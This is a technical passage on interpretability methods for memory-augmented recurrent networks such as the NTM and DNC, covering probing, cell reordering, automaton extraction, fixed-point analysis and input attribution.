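A successful probe on the controller can also mislead. Suppose a network writes a symbol to memory at step 5, keeps no trace of it in the controller, and reads it back at step 40. In most designs, the readout enters the controller at the next step, so a probe at step 41 will decode the symbol. The probe would be just as accurate if the controller had held the symbol all along, so its accuracy cannot be used to determine where the symbol was stored.

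This ambiguity may affect one of Koppula and colleagues' results. They examined Listen-Attend-Spell, a speech recogniser in which some recurrent layers encode the audio and others write out the letters. At each step, an attention mechanism selects some of the encoder's stored outputs and passes them to the writing layers. Koppula and colleagues recovered past letters much more accurately from the writing layers than from the encoder. They suggest that the writing layers accumulate more information about the past, or that letters are easier to recover there because those layers work with letters. Attention may also keep supplying some of this information from the encoder's outputs, which contain information about letters too.

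Probing at every step helps to some extent. If the probe cannot decode a symbol between steps 6 and 40 but can right after a read, the memory is the likely source. But many networks read at every step. A stack that always returns its top item keeps refreshing the controller's copy for as long as the item stays on top, so probe accuracy is high throughout. A period of low accuracy could also mean the controller kept the symbol in a form the probe could not read.

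A feedforward controller removes the ambiguity. In *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (2016), which introduced the DNC, Graves, Wayne and colleagues used one in a copying experiment so that the controller could not store the sequence. Any earlier input that a probe recovers from such a controller must have come from the memory. This doesn't help with a network that already has a recurrent controller, because replacing the controller would mean training and studying a different network.

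The DNC also has a direct path from memory to output, which adds a weighted copy of the current readout to the controller's contribution. An item can therefore affect the answer before it reaches the controller. If a probe on the controller doesn't find the item when the network answers correctly, the answer may have come along this path.

### Cells without fixed roles

Examining the controller is not enough, but plots and probes of the memory cells are also hard to interpret because a cell's number may mean nothing. For example, suppose four cells hold A, B, C and D in that order, and a network finds items only by comparing them with a key. If the cells were rearranged as C, A, D, B, the key for A would still find A and the readout would be the same. But if the network finds A and then shifts one cell to the right, it reaches B in the original order and D in the new one. If the original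 order were instead rotated to D, A, B, C, the network would reach B again.

The NTM's formulas show which rearrangements are harmless in general. Let $\pi$ be a reordering that moves the contents of cell $i$ to cell $\pi(i)$, together with any addressing weight the cell had at the previous step. For addressing by content, the new weight of cell $\pi(i)$ is

$$w'^{\,c}_t(\pi(i)) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta_t K(k_t, M_t(i))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\beta_t K(k_t, M_t(j))\big)} = w^c_t(i)$$

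The sum in the denominator contains the same terms in a different order. Each item therefore keeps its weight, and the readout is unchanged. Blending with the previous weights, sharpening and writing also keep each item matched to its weight, because they act on each cell separately, apart from a sum that does not depend on order. With content addressing alone, all $N!$ orders of $N$ cells therefore give the controller the same readouts.

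Shifting is more restrictive. The NTM computes the shifted weights as

$$\tilde{w}_t(i) = \sum_{j=0}^{N-1} w^g_t(j)\, s_t(i-j)$$

where $s_t$ gives the weight of each shift and the cells form a ring, so that the last cell is next to the first. After the reordering, the weight that passes from item $j$ to item $i$ depends on $s_t(\pi(i)-\pi(j))$ instead of $s_t(i-j)$. For these to agree whatever shift the controller chooses, neighbours must remain neighbours in the same direction, so $\pi(i+1) = \pi(i)+1$ around the ring. The only such reorderings are rotations, $\pi(i) = i + c$, of which there are $N$. Reversing the ring also works if left and right shifts always have equal weight. Otherwise it requires a controller that shifts left wherever the original shifts right, which a second training run might well produce.

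| Memory | Reorderings that make no difference to the controller | Number for 20 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Content addressing only | All | About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| NTM with shifts | Rotations | 20 |
| DNC | All, except where equally unused cells compete for a write | About 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Stack | None, because depth defines position | 1 |

The DNC belongs with content-addressed memories because it stores the order of its writes in the link matrix, whose rows and columns can be rearranged along with the memory cells.

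Wang and colleagues trained an NTM with 20 memory cells to reverse sequences. According to the procedure they inferred, it started writing at cell 17, so a sequence of ten vectors would fill cells 17 to 19 and then cells 0 to 6. The starting cell is arbitrary, since a network that started at cell 4 would reverse sequences equally well.

Arbitrary numbering especially affects averages. Wang and colleagues averaged over 500 sequences of the same length in a single trained network, where a given cell could have the same role each time. Averaging over two networks that start at cells 17 and 4 would give a mean starting position of 10.5, where neither network starts. A mean can mislead even within one step of one run. If a network divides its weight equally between cells 19 and 0, which are neighbours on the ring, the weighted average is 9.5, on the opposite side. Measuring positions relative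 to the first write solves the problem of different starting cells, but averaging positions on a ring requires a circular mean.

Ordinary RNNs have a milder version of this difficulty. The units of an LSTM can also be renumbered if their weights move with them, so unit 7 in one trained network has no particular relation to unit 7 in another. Within a single network, though, the weights give unit 7 the same role on every input. An NTM or DNC memory cell has no trainable weights of its own, so its role can change from one input to the next. The DNC is especially prone to this because it writes to the least-used cell, which depends on what it has written and freed before. Probing the memory as one long vector is then unreliable, because a linear probe learns a separate weight for every number in every cell and may fail to find an intact item that has moved to another cell.

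Some designs do give cells an identity. *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine* (2016) describes an NTM that learns an address vector for each cell during training, which means a particular cell can have a lasting role within that network. But a second network could learn the same addresses in a different order, so comparing cells by number across training runs would still be unreliable.

### Probing the memory itself

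The DNC paper contains two of the more careful attempts to decode an external memory, and neither relies on cell numbers. In one experiment, the DNC received a description of part of the London Underground as a list of connections, each made of two stations and a line. It then had to follow a route from a starting station along a given series of lines. Graves and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to recover the connection the network was receiving at each write, using 40,000 vectors that it had written to memory.

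Graves and colleagues then applied this decoder to other vectors. In their example, a search key decoded to a connection without a destination, and the cell it retrieved contained the full connection, ending at Tottenham Court Road. The method suits this kind of memory because written vectors, keys and cell contents all share the same coordinates, since the network stores the written vectors directly and compares keys directly with cell contents. The decoder also works on any cell, wherever the item is stored. For the plot, they arranged the cells in the order they were written.

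In the second experiment, the network solved a puzzle by moving numbered blocks on a small board. It first received several goals, each made of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2", and was only later told which goal to carry out. Graves and colleagues identified the cells that the network read when it was told the goal. They averaged the contents of these cells as of their last write, which could be about 60 steps before the first move, into one vector. A logistic regression on this vector predicted the first move with 89% accuracy, compared with 17% for guesses based on how often each move occurred. Graves and colleagues concluded that the network had written its decision to memory before acting on it and had therefore learned to plan.

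This result avoids all three difficulties described above. The classifier read the memory instead of the controller, the network had stored the information well before it was needed, and the network's own reads determined which cells to examine. The result shows that the memory contained information that largely determined the first move.

It is less certain that this information was a decision. The network received the board as input along with the goals, so the cells may have recorded both the constraints and the blocks' positions. The classifier might then have computed a good first move from these before the network had chosen one. A linear classifier has limited ability to combine facts in this way, which makes Graves and colleagues' interpretation more plausible. But the 17% baseline reflects only how common each move is. A stronger comparison would train the same classifier directly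 on the constraints and the starting board, then compare its accuracy with the 89% result.

### Old contents and unused information

A probe may correctly decode the contents of a memory cell that the network no longer uses. An LSTM has few cells, so new information tends to replace old. An external memory with spare cells can store new information without overwriting the old, and the DNC does not erase a cell's contents when it frees the cell.

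Csordás and Schmidhuber examined the consequences in a task where the network has to store and repeat several sequences, one after another. Together, the sequences are too long for the memory, so the network must reuse its cells. It might mark the first cell of a sequence with a recognisable pattern so that it can find the beginning again. After the first sequence, that cell counts as free but still contains the mark. When the network searches for the beginning of the second sequence, the old and new marks match equally well.

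Csordás and Schmidhuber changed the DNC so that freeing a cell also clears it. With this change and another that sharpens the record of the order in which cells were written, the network solved a long version of the task that the original could not solve. They suspect the original failed because of data left in freed cells, but they say this is hard to prove because neither the written vectors nor the search keys are easy to interpret.

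A probe on a freed cell would decode the old sequence as accurately as before the cell was freed. Its accuracy would be the same whether the network ignored the cell, read it again to use the old sequence or retrieved it by mistake. Csordás and Schmidhuber's results suggest that mistaken retrieval happens, so old contents may cause errors.

In a stratified stack, some decodable information provably has no effect. No operation raises an item's strength once it has fallen, so an item whose strength has reached zero contributes nothing to any later readout, even though a probe can still decode its vector perfectly.

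Addressing weights help distinguish live memory contents from old ones in an NTM or DNC, but they don't show conclusively which contents the network uses. Content addressing gives every cell some positive weight. Even a cell with almost no weight slightly affects the weights of the others, because its similarity to the key appears in their denominator. A large read weight shows that a cell's contents entered the readout, but the controller may not use them. To establish that the network uses an item, one has to change it and observe what happens to the output.

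### Controls for the probe

A separate problem is that a probe may perform well because it has learned the task itself. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so the probe can only succeed by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

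A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two were almost equally accurate at tagging, but the second could have done it largely by memorising words. When Hewitt and Liang reduced its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and tagging accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

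Hupkes and colleagues and the DNC paper used linear probes, which are less open to this objection. Koppula and colleagues' decoders were neural networks that generally had at least as many parameters as the recurrent layers they examined. A control task like Hewitt and Liang's would not help much in testing these decoders, because if the state reveals which character came two steps earlier, it also reveals any random tag attached to that character. Even a good decoder would therefore score highly on the control. A more serious concern is that text is predictable. A decoder that finds the letters "he" in the state can predict that a "t" came before them, and will often be right even if the state does not encode the "t".

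Other researchers have criticised control tasks on related grounds. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word such as "love" always has the same tag in the control task, whereas in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb, so the control may be unrealistically easy to memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe's control accuracy of 74.48% made it look the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the message needed to convey the labels to someone who already has the internal vectors. This length reflects both how accurately a probe predicts the labels and how hard they are to extract.

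Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a check on probes. A recent variation would suit external memories particularly well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can predict only by detecting the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

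The contents of an external memory can reveal position too. Csordás and Schmidhuber suspect that one of their networks learned a counter and used it as a search key, which would require the cells to hold something like a counter. If the probed variable tends to change over the course of a sequence, a probe might predict it from the counter. Researchers could test for this by shuffling the real labels among contents written at the same step or, where cell numbers have a stable meaning, to the same cell. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones is using more than position, though it would do so just as easily on an item that the network has already popped.

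## Can the network's procedure still be extracted as an automaton or a dynamical system?

Probes recover what a network stores at one moment. To describe its procedure, a researcher also needs the rule that takes it from one state to the next. Ordinary RNNs have two well-developed methods for finding this rule. Automaton extraction replaces the network with a finite list of states and transitions. Fixed-point analysis treats the network as a dynamical system and looks for hidden states that the network's update leaves unchanged. Both methods assume that the hidden state and the input determine the next hidden state, which is false when the network also reads from an external memory.

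### Automata from hidden states

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including one starting state. Each combination of state and input symbol leads to exactly one next state, and each state is labeled accept or reject. Omlin and Giles (1996) extracted such automata by dividing every dimension of the hidden state into equal intervals, which cuts the space of hidden states into boxes. They began with the box that contained the network's initial state, fed in every possible symbol, noted which boxes the network reached, and repeated the process from those boxes. The boxes became the automaton's states, and a single hidden state from each box determined the transitions out of that box.

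Dividing each dimension into intervals worked for networks with eight hidden values, where two intervals per dimension give 256 boxes. With 50 hidden values, the same division gives $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, boxes. Other researchers grouped the hidden states by clustering instead. Either way, the researcher has to choose the partition before the extraction starts, and the method cannot detect when the partition is too coarse.

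In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) used the extraction process to refine the partition. They applied L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of query, with the trained RNN as the teacher. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes an automaton, which the teacher either accepts or rejects with a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

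L* distinguishes states by trying continuations. In the language of balanced parentheses, for example, the strings "(" and ")" are both unbalanced, so at first they look alike. Adding ")" gives "()" and "))", of which only "()" is balanced, so the two original strings lead to different states. Once L* has resolved all contradictions, it builds the smallest automaton that fits its data and submits it as an equivalence query. Each counterexample supplies a new continuation for distinguishing states.

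The RNN answers a membership query by classifying the string, but it cannot answer an equivalence query directly because there are infinitely many strings to check. Weiss and colleagues therefore compared the proposed automaton with a rougher one, built by partitioning the RNN's hidden states, starting from a single region. They explored the two automata in parallel. If they found a string that the RNN and the proposed automaton classified differently, that string was a counterexample.

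A conflict could also arise when one region of hidden states matched two different states of the proposed automaton. Since L* proposes only minimal automata, some continuation must be accepted from one of those states and rejected from the other. Weiss and colleagues appended this continuation to the strings that had led to the region and ran the results through the RNN. If the RNN classified any of them differently from the proposed automaton, that string was a counterexample. Otherwise, the region was too coarse, and they split it with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of vectors. They deliberately made the first split aggressive, cutting along ten dimensions at once, and each later split added one region.

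Every counterexample found this way is certain, because the RNN itself has classified the string. Acceptance is weaker evidence, since the two automata can agree and still both differ from the network.

On seven small benchmark languages, the method recovered the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. Weiss and colleagues then trained networks on randomly generated languages that require a ten-state automaton. The extracted automata agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of test strings, including strings of 1,000 symbols. The older method, which divides the state space into boxes, did not finish on these networks within 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

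The more interesting results concern networks that had not learned what they seemed to have learned. One GRU classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings of letters and parentheses correctly. Each automaton that L* proposed for it handled nesting only up to a certain depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one, up to eight. The next-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. An LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings, but the method soon found that it wrongly accepted "25.net". Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds.

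The method could not extract a usable automaton from the email network. One proposed automaton had 134 states and was hardly better than guessing on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to capture, and they report that such failures are common for networks that have generalised badly.

### What a stack changes

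Membership queries work just as well on a stack-augmented network, because they only require knowing whether it accepts a string. The difficulty is in partitioning the network's states, because two strings can lead to the same controller state and stack readout but differ in which continuations are valid. Suppose a network recognises balanced strings of round and square brackets. It pushes every opening bracket and pops when the matching closing bracket arrives, and its controller stays in one state as long as there is no error. After both "([" and "[[", the controller is in that state and the readout is "[", but appending "])" balances only the first string.

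L* will detect this through membership queries and give the two strings different states. The proposed automaton then conflicts with the partition, and since the automaton is correct here, the region needs splitting. However, the two vectors are identical, so no classifier can separate them. A trained controller may retain some trace of the first bracket, but a split based on that trace might fail for longer strings.

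The partition therefore has to cover the whole configuration, which includes the memory's contents. This removes the ambiguity but exposes a problem with the size of the automaton. With two bracket types, there are $2^l$ possible stack contents at depth $l$, so the number up to depth $d$ is

$$\sum_{l=0}^{d} 2^l = 2^{d+1} - 1$$

An exact automaton needs a separate state for each of these stack contents, because each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. With one bracket type, only the depth matters, so $d+1$ states are enough. Both cases need one more state for strings that can no longer be completed correctly.

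| Maximum depth | States for one bracket type | States for two bracket types |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 15 |
| 6 | 7 | 127 |
| 8 | 9 | 511 |
| 12 | 13 | 8,191 |
| 14 | 15 | 32,767 |

Weiss and colleagues used only one type of parenthesis in their experiment, so an automaton needed few states to track nesting to depth eight. They say extraction can take too long for automata of more than 30,000 states, and an automaton for two bracket types exceeds that number at depth 14. An automaton of any size covers nesting only up to some depth, while a stack has no limit in principle. The number of states is also a problem for an ordinary RNN that has learned two bracket types. In a network with a stack, the hidden state also may not distinguish between different sequences of open brackets at all.

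A researcher could avoid the partition by answering equivalence queries with random strings, which requires no access to the network's internal states. When Weiss and colleagues tried this on their parenthesis networks, it reached only depth two for the GRU and three for an LSTM, compared with eight for both when they used the hidden states.

Even a perfect result from L* would reveal little about the memory. Any language that a finite automaton can recognise has only one minimal automaton, apart from the names of the states. L* would therefore extract the same automaton from an LSTM that counts brackets in its cells and a network that stores them on a stack, if both accepted the same strings.

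### Extracting a pushdown automaton

The natural response is to extract a machine that has its own stack. For the two bracket types, a pushdown automaton needs twelve rules at any nesting depth, one for each combination of the four input symbols and the three possible readings of the top of the stack (a round bracket, a square bracket or an empty stack).

Researchers were doing this in the early 1990s. *Learning Context-free Grammars* (Das, Giles and Sun, 1992) and *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton* (Sun, Giles and colleagues, 1993) describe an RNN joined to a continuous stack. The stack works much like the stratified stacks of two decades later, except that each symbol has a length instead of a strength, and a single action neuron with a value between −1 and 1 controls the stack. A positive value pushes the current input symbol with that length, and a negative value removes a length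 equal to its magnitude from the top.

Sun and colleagues noted that such a network is not an ordinary state machine, because the next stack reading depends on the whole history of inputs and actions, not just on the current state, reading and action. They therefore kept the stack in the extracted machine and made the actions and hidden states discrete. They rounded each action to −1, 0 or 1, so that the stack held only whole symbols, and grouped the hidden states either by clustering them or by rounding each neuron separately. For each combination of state and reading they had found, they then fed in every input symbol and recorded the next state and the stack action. If the resulting machine made mistakes, they repeated the process with a finer grouping.

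In the simplest test, Sun and colleagues trained a network with three state neurons on 50 strings of parentheses. It classified all strings of up to 20 symbols correctly but failed on longer ones as small errors accumulated. In a random sample of strings 50 to 100 symbols long, the extracted automaton correctly classified every string that the network had got wrong. They also extracted a six-state automaton from a network trained on strings of ones followed by equally many zeros, and reduced it to four states.

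These two languages are weak tests of an external memory. As Sun and colleagues point out, the parenthesis network uses its stack only as a counter, and its actions do not depend on which symbol it reads. In their third, more demanding language, each string is a sequence of a's and b's, a marker c, and the same sequence reversed, so the network has to compare each new symbol with the one on top of the stack.

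The trained network misclassified four of the 29,523 strings of up to nine symbols. In one of these, "ababcbaba", the network should have read a full "a" from the stack at the seventh symbol but read a mixture of about 0.65 "a" and 0.35 "b". It then popped only 0.28 instead of 1, and too much remained on the stack at the end. After rounding, the network classified all 21,523,359 strings of up to 15 symbols correctly. Sun and colleagues report that the automata extracted for all three languages are correct for strings of any length.

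This answers the objection about unbounded nesting, and the extracted rules show what the network does with its stack. Das and colleagues found that a network trained to tell odd counts from even ones ignored its stack, so its extracted rules would contain no pushes or pops. But the method relied on a very restricted memory. The stack held only input symbols, each with its own coordinate, so a reading gave the amount of each symbol. A single number controlled the stack. Training also encouraged the network to use the stack in a particular way, because a string counted as legal only if the network ended in the right state with an empty stack.

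The networks also needed outside help to learn the harder languages. Das and colleagues used a teacher with knowledge of the grammar to mark the point where a string could no longer become legal. Some of their networks did not learn without these hints. For the reversed strings, Sun and colleagues used similar hints and also had to give the controller a more complex way of computing its actions.

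Later stacks lack some of these conveniences. If the controller computes the vectors it pushes, a researcher would first have to group them into a finite set of symbols. A superposition stack also mixes items across levels, although Joulin and Mikolov's success with rounded actions suggests that a trained network can sometimes do without the mixing. With an NTM, the researcher would have to round the addressing weights, the erase and add vectors and the cell contents, and the network might not work afterwards.

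Combining this approach with L* also faces a theoretical obstacle. As Sun and colleagues mention, no algorithm can decide, in general, whether two pushdown automata recognise the same language. An algorithm does exist for deterministic pushdown automata, the kind they extracted, but it was discovered after their report.

Later work in this line moved towards building known rules into the network. *The Neural State Pushdown Automata* (Mali, Ororbia and Giles, 2019) replaced the continuous stack with a digital one and showed how to program an automaton into the network. It also reported that many RNNs without such prior knowledge failed to learn context-free languages, with or without a memory. In *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine* (2020), the weights also represent the rules of an automaton chosen beforehand. These networks are transparent because their rules were built in,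 so they don't show that extraction would work on a network that has learned its own way of using a memory.

### Fixed points and line attractors

Automata suit tasks that classify sequences of discrete symbols. For tasks where the hidden state changes gradually, researchers use a method that Sussillo and Barak introduced in 2013, which finds the network's fixed points. A fixed point is a hidden state that the network maps to itself, usually when the input is zero. Near a fixed point, linear equations approximate the network's behaviour and are much easier to understand.

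Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, applied it to networks that judge whether a text is positive or negative. They trained four types of RNN on each of three datasets. To find fixed points, they used gradient methods to minimise

$$q = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

where $F$ is the network's update, $N$ is the number of values in the hidden state, and the second argument is the zero input. They started from many hidden states that the network had actually visited and counted a result as a fixed point if $q$ was below $10^{-8}$. This gave about 500 points for each architecture.

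In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, these points lay along a curve. Positive words pushed the hidden state towards one end and negative words towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. The curve's direction also matched the weights that turn the hidden state into a prediction. This structure is called a line attractor. The hidden state returns to the line after a disturbance but can rest anywhere along it, so its position can store a running total.

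To measure how long the total lasts, Maheswaranathan and colleagues examined small deviations $\Delta h$ from a fixed point, which follow

$$\Delta h_t = J^{\text{rec}}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + J^{\text{inp}}\,x_t$$

The matrices contain the derivatives of $F$ with respect to the hidden state and the input. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J^{\text{rec}}$ is the factor by which a deviation in one direction shrinks or grows per step, and its time constant is $|1/\log|\lambda||$. The slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average review was about 175 words long. After 175 words, 84% of a deviation remains if $\lambda$ is 0.999 (a time constant of about 1,000 words), and 17% remains if $\lambda$ is 0.99 (about 100 words).

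The line attractor explains only part of what these networks do. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each review, and the RNN's accuracy fell by about 4%, which would not happen if it only kept a running total. They traced the loss to words such as "not" and "extremely", which push the state off the line for five to ten steps and change the effect of the words that follow. Adding such effects to a simple word-counting model recovered more than 90% of the RNN's advantage over it. This is good evidence that they had found the mechanism, because the improvement appeared in a separate model.

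Other tasks produce other structures. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024), in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, trained RNNs to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven categories. They found a small number of attractors and saddle points, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others. They also explain that an attractor's dimension generally reflects how many quantities the network has to remember. A network that classifies sentiment has to remember only one, which partly explains why its dynamics are so simple.

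### Fixed points of a whole configuration

In a network with external memory, a fixed point requires the whole configuration to stay unchanged, including the controller state, the memory contents and the addressing weights. An LSTM controller with 100 units has 200 state values. A memory with 20 cells of 20 numbers each adds 400, and one read head and one write head add 40 addressing weights, for a total of 640. In a DNC, the link matrix would add another 400. That is too many dimensions to divide each one into intervals, but a gradient search for fixed points can handle several hundred variables. The size of the configuration is a less serious obstacle than the fact that it keeps changing.

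For an NTM, the condition follows from the write operation. A write leaves cell $i$ unchanged only if

$$M(i) * \big(1 - w(i)\,e\big) + w(i)\,a = M(i), \quad\text{that is,}\quad w(i)\,\big(a - e * M(i)\big) = 0$$

So the cell must either receive no weight or already contain what the write would leave there. The addressing weights must also stay the same. In the copying procedure that Graves and colleagues inferred, the network moves one cell along at each step. This shift would leave the weights unchanged only if they were all equal, but they are focused on one cell. The configuration therefore has no fixed point while the network is moving through its memory, even if the controller's state is constant.

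Measuring positions relative to the head does not help, because the stored items then move past the head and look the same from one step to the next only if all the cells have the same contents. On a ring of 20 cells, the head returns to its starting point after 20 steps, so one could search for configurations that repeat after 20 steps, but this works only if the network has stopped changing the contents. A stratified stack is even harder to handle, because its matrix gains a row at every step and so its configuration never repeats.

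Some networks may stop writing to memory and moving through it when the input is zero. These networks have fixed points, but too many to be informative. If nothing alters the memory, there is a fixed point for every set of contents with which the controller can settle. In the example above, all 400 numbers in the memory could vary independently, so the linear equations would have 400 eigenvalues close to 1, whereas the sentiment network has a single very slow direction. These eigenvalues would confirm that the memory stores information, which is already known from its design, but would not show which information matters.

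One way out is to hold the memory constant and analyse the controller alone. This discards the route by which the controller affects its own future through the memory. A model with one controller value $h$ and one memory value $m$ shows how much can be lost:

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,m_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,h_{t-1}$$

The second equation is an NTM write with a weight of 0.1, full erasure and $h$ as the new content. Suppose both values are zero and a single input raises $h$ to 1. If $m$ stays fixed at 0, $h$ falls to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and after ten steps it is about 0.001. The analysis would find a single fixed point and suggest that the system forgets its input almost at once. If $m$ is free to change, $h$ falls to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.22, then settles at one sixth and stays there. Every pair with $h = m$ is a fixed point, so the complete system has a line attractor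 that an analysis of the controller alone would miss.

Holding the memory constant also requires choosing its contents. In the bracket network, the controller's behaviour depends only on the readout, so the memory contents "([" and "[[" would give identical results, and the buried bracket would again go unnoticed.

Some designs reduce these difficulties. The simplified NTM in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019) always reads and writes the first entry of its memory, so there is no moving write position to follow, although the contents still change.

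The network in *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* goes further, because it writes to each address only once and then keeps the contents. With $L$ addresses, the memory can change at most $L$ times, and after the last change it can accurately be treated as constant. Training does not adjust the weights of the network's recurrent part, the reservoir. If the reservoir is contractive, meaning that any two of its states move closer together under the same input, it has exactly one fixed point for each constant input and approaches it whatever came before. After a long enough run of b's, the state of the reservoir alone therefore no longer shows whether the run began with an "a". The paper proves that the added memory lets such networks recognise every language that a finite automaton can. A fixed-point analysis of the reservoir would look the same with or without the memory. It would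 also miss the moment of recall, when a stored vector replaces the entire hidden state in one step, because a linear approximation around a fixed point cannot describe such a jump.

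## Can an output be traced to its inputs through a memory?

Attribution methods try to identify which inputs were responsible for a particular output. If a network classifies a review as negative, for example, an attribution method scores each word by its contribution to that decision. In a network with an external memory, an input can affect the output just by changing which memory cell the network reads, and some attribution methods don't include this effect in the input's score.

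### Saliency and erasure

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, took gradient saliency over from computer vision. A network gives each class $c$ a score $S_c(e)$ that depends on the word vectors $e$. Near the actual input, a linear function approximates this score:

$$S_c(e) \approx w(e)^\top e + b, \qquad w(e) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}$$

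The saliency of each entry in a word vector is the absolute value of the score's derivative with respect to that entry, which measures how much a tiny change in the entry would alter the score.

Li and colleagues measured saliency in a plain RNN, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads a sentence in both directions. In all three, "hate" had high saliency in "I hate the movie". In the plain RNN, only the words of the second clause had high saliency in "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. Given the second clause alone, it classified that clause as positive with high confidence. It must therefore have relied on the first clause, which the saliency scores did not show.

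One reason to expect such misses is that gradients tend to shrink over many steps, which also makes plain RNNs hard to train. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) reported in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* that saliency in RNNs is biased towards late steps and can miss important earlier inputs. When they let the network attend to earlier inputs at each step, saliency identified the important inputs in synthetic data wherever they occurred.

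An external memory can provide a similar shortcut. Between a write and a later read, the gradient for a stored vector is multiplied only by the factor $1 - w_t(i)\,e_t$ at each step, and this factor is 1 as long as the network does not write to the cell. Fading gradients are therefore less of a problem for stored contents than for an ordinary hidden state.

Erasure measures a word's importance without using gradients. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, criticised saliency for assuming that the score is a linear combination of the inputs. They erased a word, ran the network again and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. On average, erasing "wonderful" had an importance of 9.5 in a bidirectional LSTM, 3.3 in an LSTM and 0.7 in a plain RNN. Some words had negative importance, which means the network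 did better without them. One was "shame" in a favourable review of a film that "evokes shame" in its characters.

Because erasure reruns the whole network, it captures every effect of a word, including those that pass through a memory. It doesn't show which route the effects took, though, and it can miss a word whose information is also available elsewhere in the input. The result can also depend on how the word is erased. If an NTM writes each input to the next cell, deleting a word moves every later item back by one cell, whereas replacing the word's vector with zeros leaves later items in place.

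### What a gate's share should be

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the score of one class and passes it back through the network, so that the relevances in each layer add up to roughly the same total. For a neuron $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$ with relevance $R_j$, input neuron $i$ receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_i w_{ij} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)/N}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

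Here $w_{ij}$ is a connection weight, $N$ is the number of input neurons, and the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. Each input neuron receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the sum.

LSTMs also multiply neurons together, which this rule doesn't cover. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed that when a gate $z_g$ multiplies a signal $z_s$ to give $z_j = z_g \cdot z_s$, the signal should receive everything:

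$$R_g = 0, \qquad R_s = R_j$$

They argued that the gate's influence is already accounted for, because its value determined how much of the signal got through and so how much relevance $z_j$ receives. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) and *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations* (2019) describe the same rule.

The rule worked well on a bidirectional LSTM that rated film reviews. Arras and colleagues took 1,849 sentences and replaced up to five word vectors in each with zeros. They started with the most relevant words in correctly classified sentences and the least relevant words in misclassified ones. In both cases, deleting words in the order given by LRP affected accuracy more than using saliency based on squared gradients. On the misclassified sentences, saliency did worse than random deletion. A squared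 gradient is never negative, so it can't single out words that count against a class.

In longer sentences, most of the relevance fell in the second half. Arras and colleagues suggest that reviewers tend to put their strongest judgements last. Fading can't fully explain the pattern, because the network also read each sentence backwards. For the neutral class, though, relevance collected at the last steps of each reading direction, as fading would produce.

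Contextual decomposition, from Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, treats gates differently. It splits the LSTM's state into a part $\beta_t$ that comes only from a chosen phrase and a part $\gamma_t$ that involves anything else:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$$

To split a gate, the method first has to divide a nonlinear function of a sum among its terms. For two terms, it averages what $y_1$ adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

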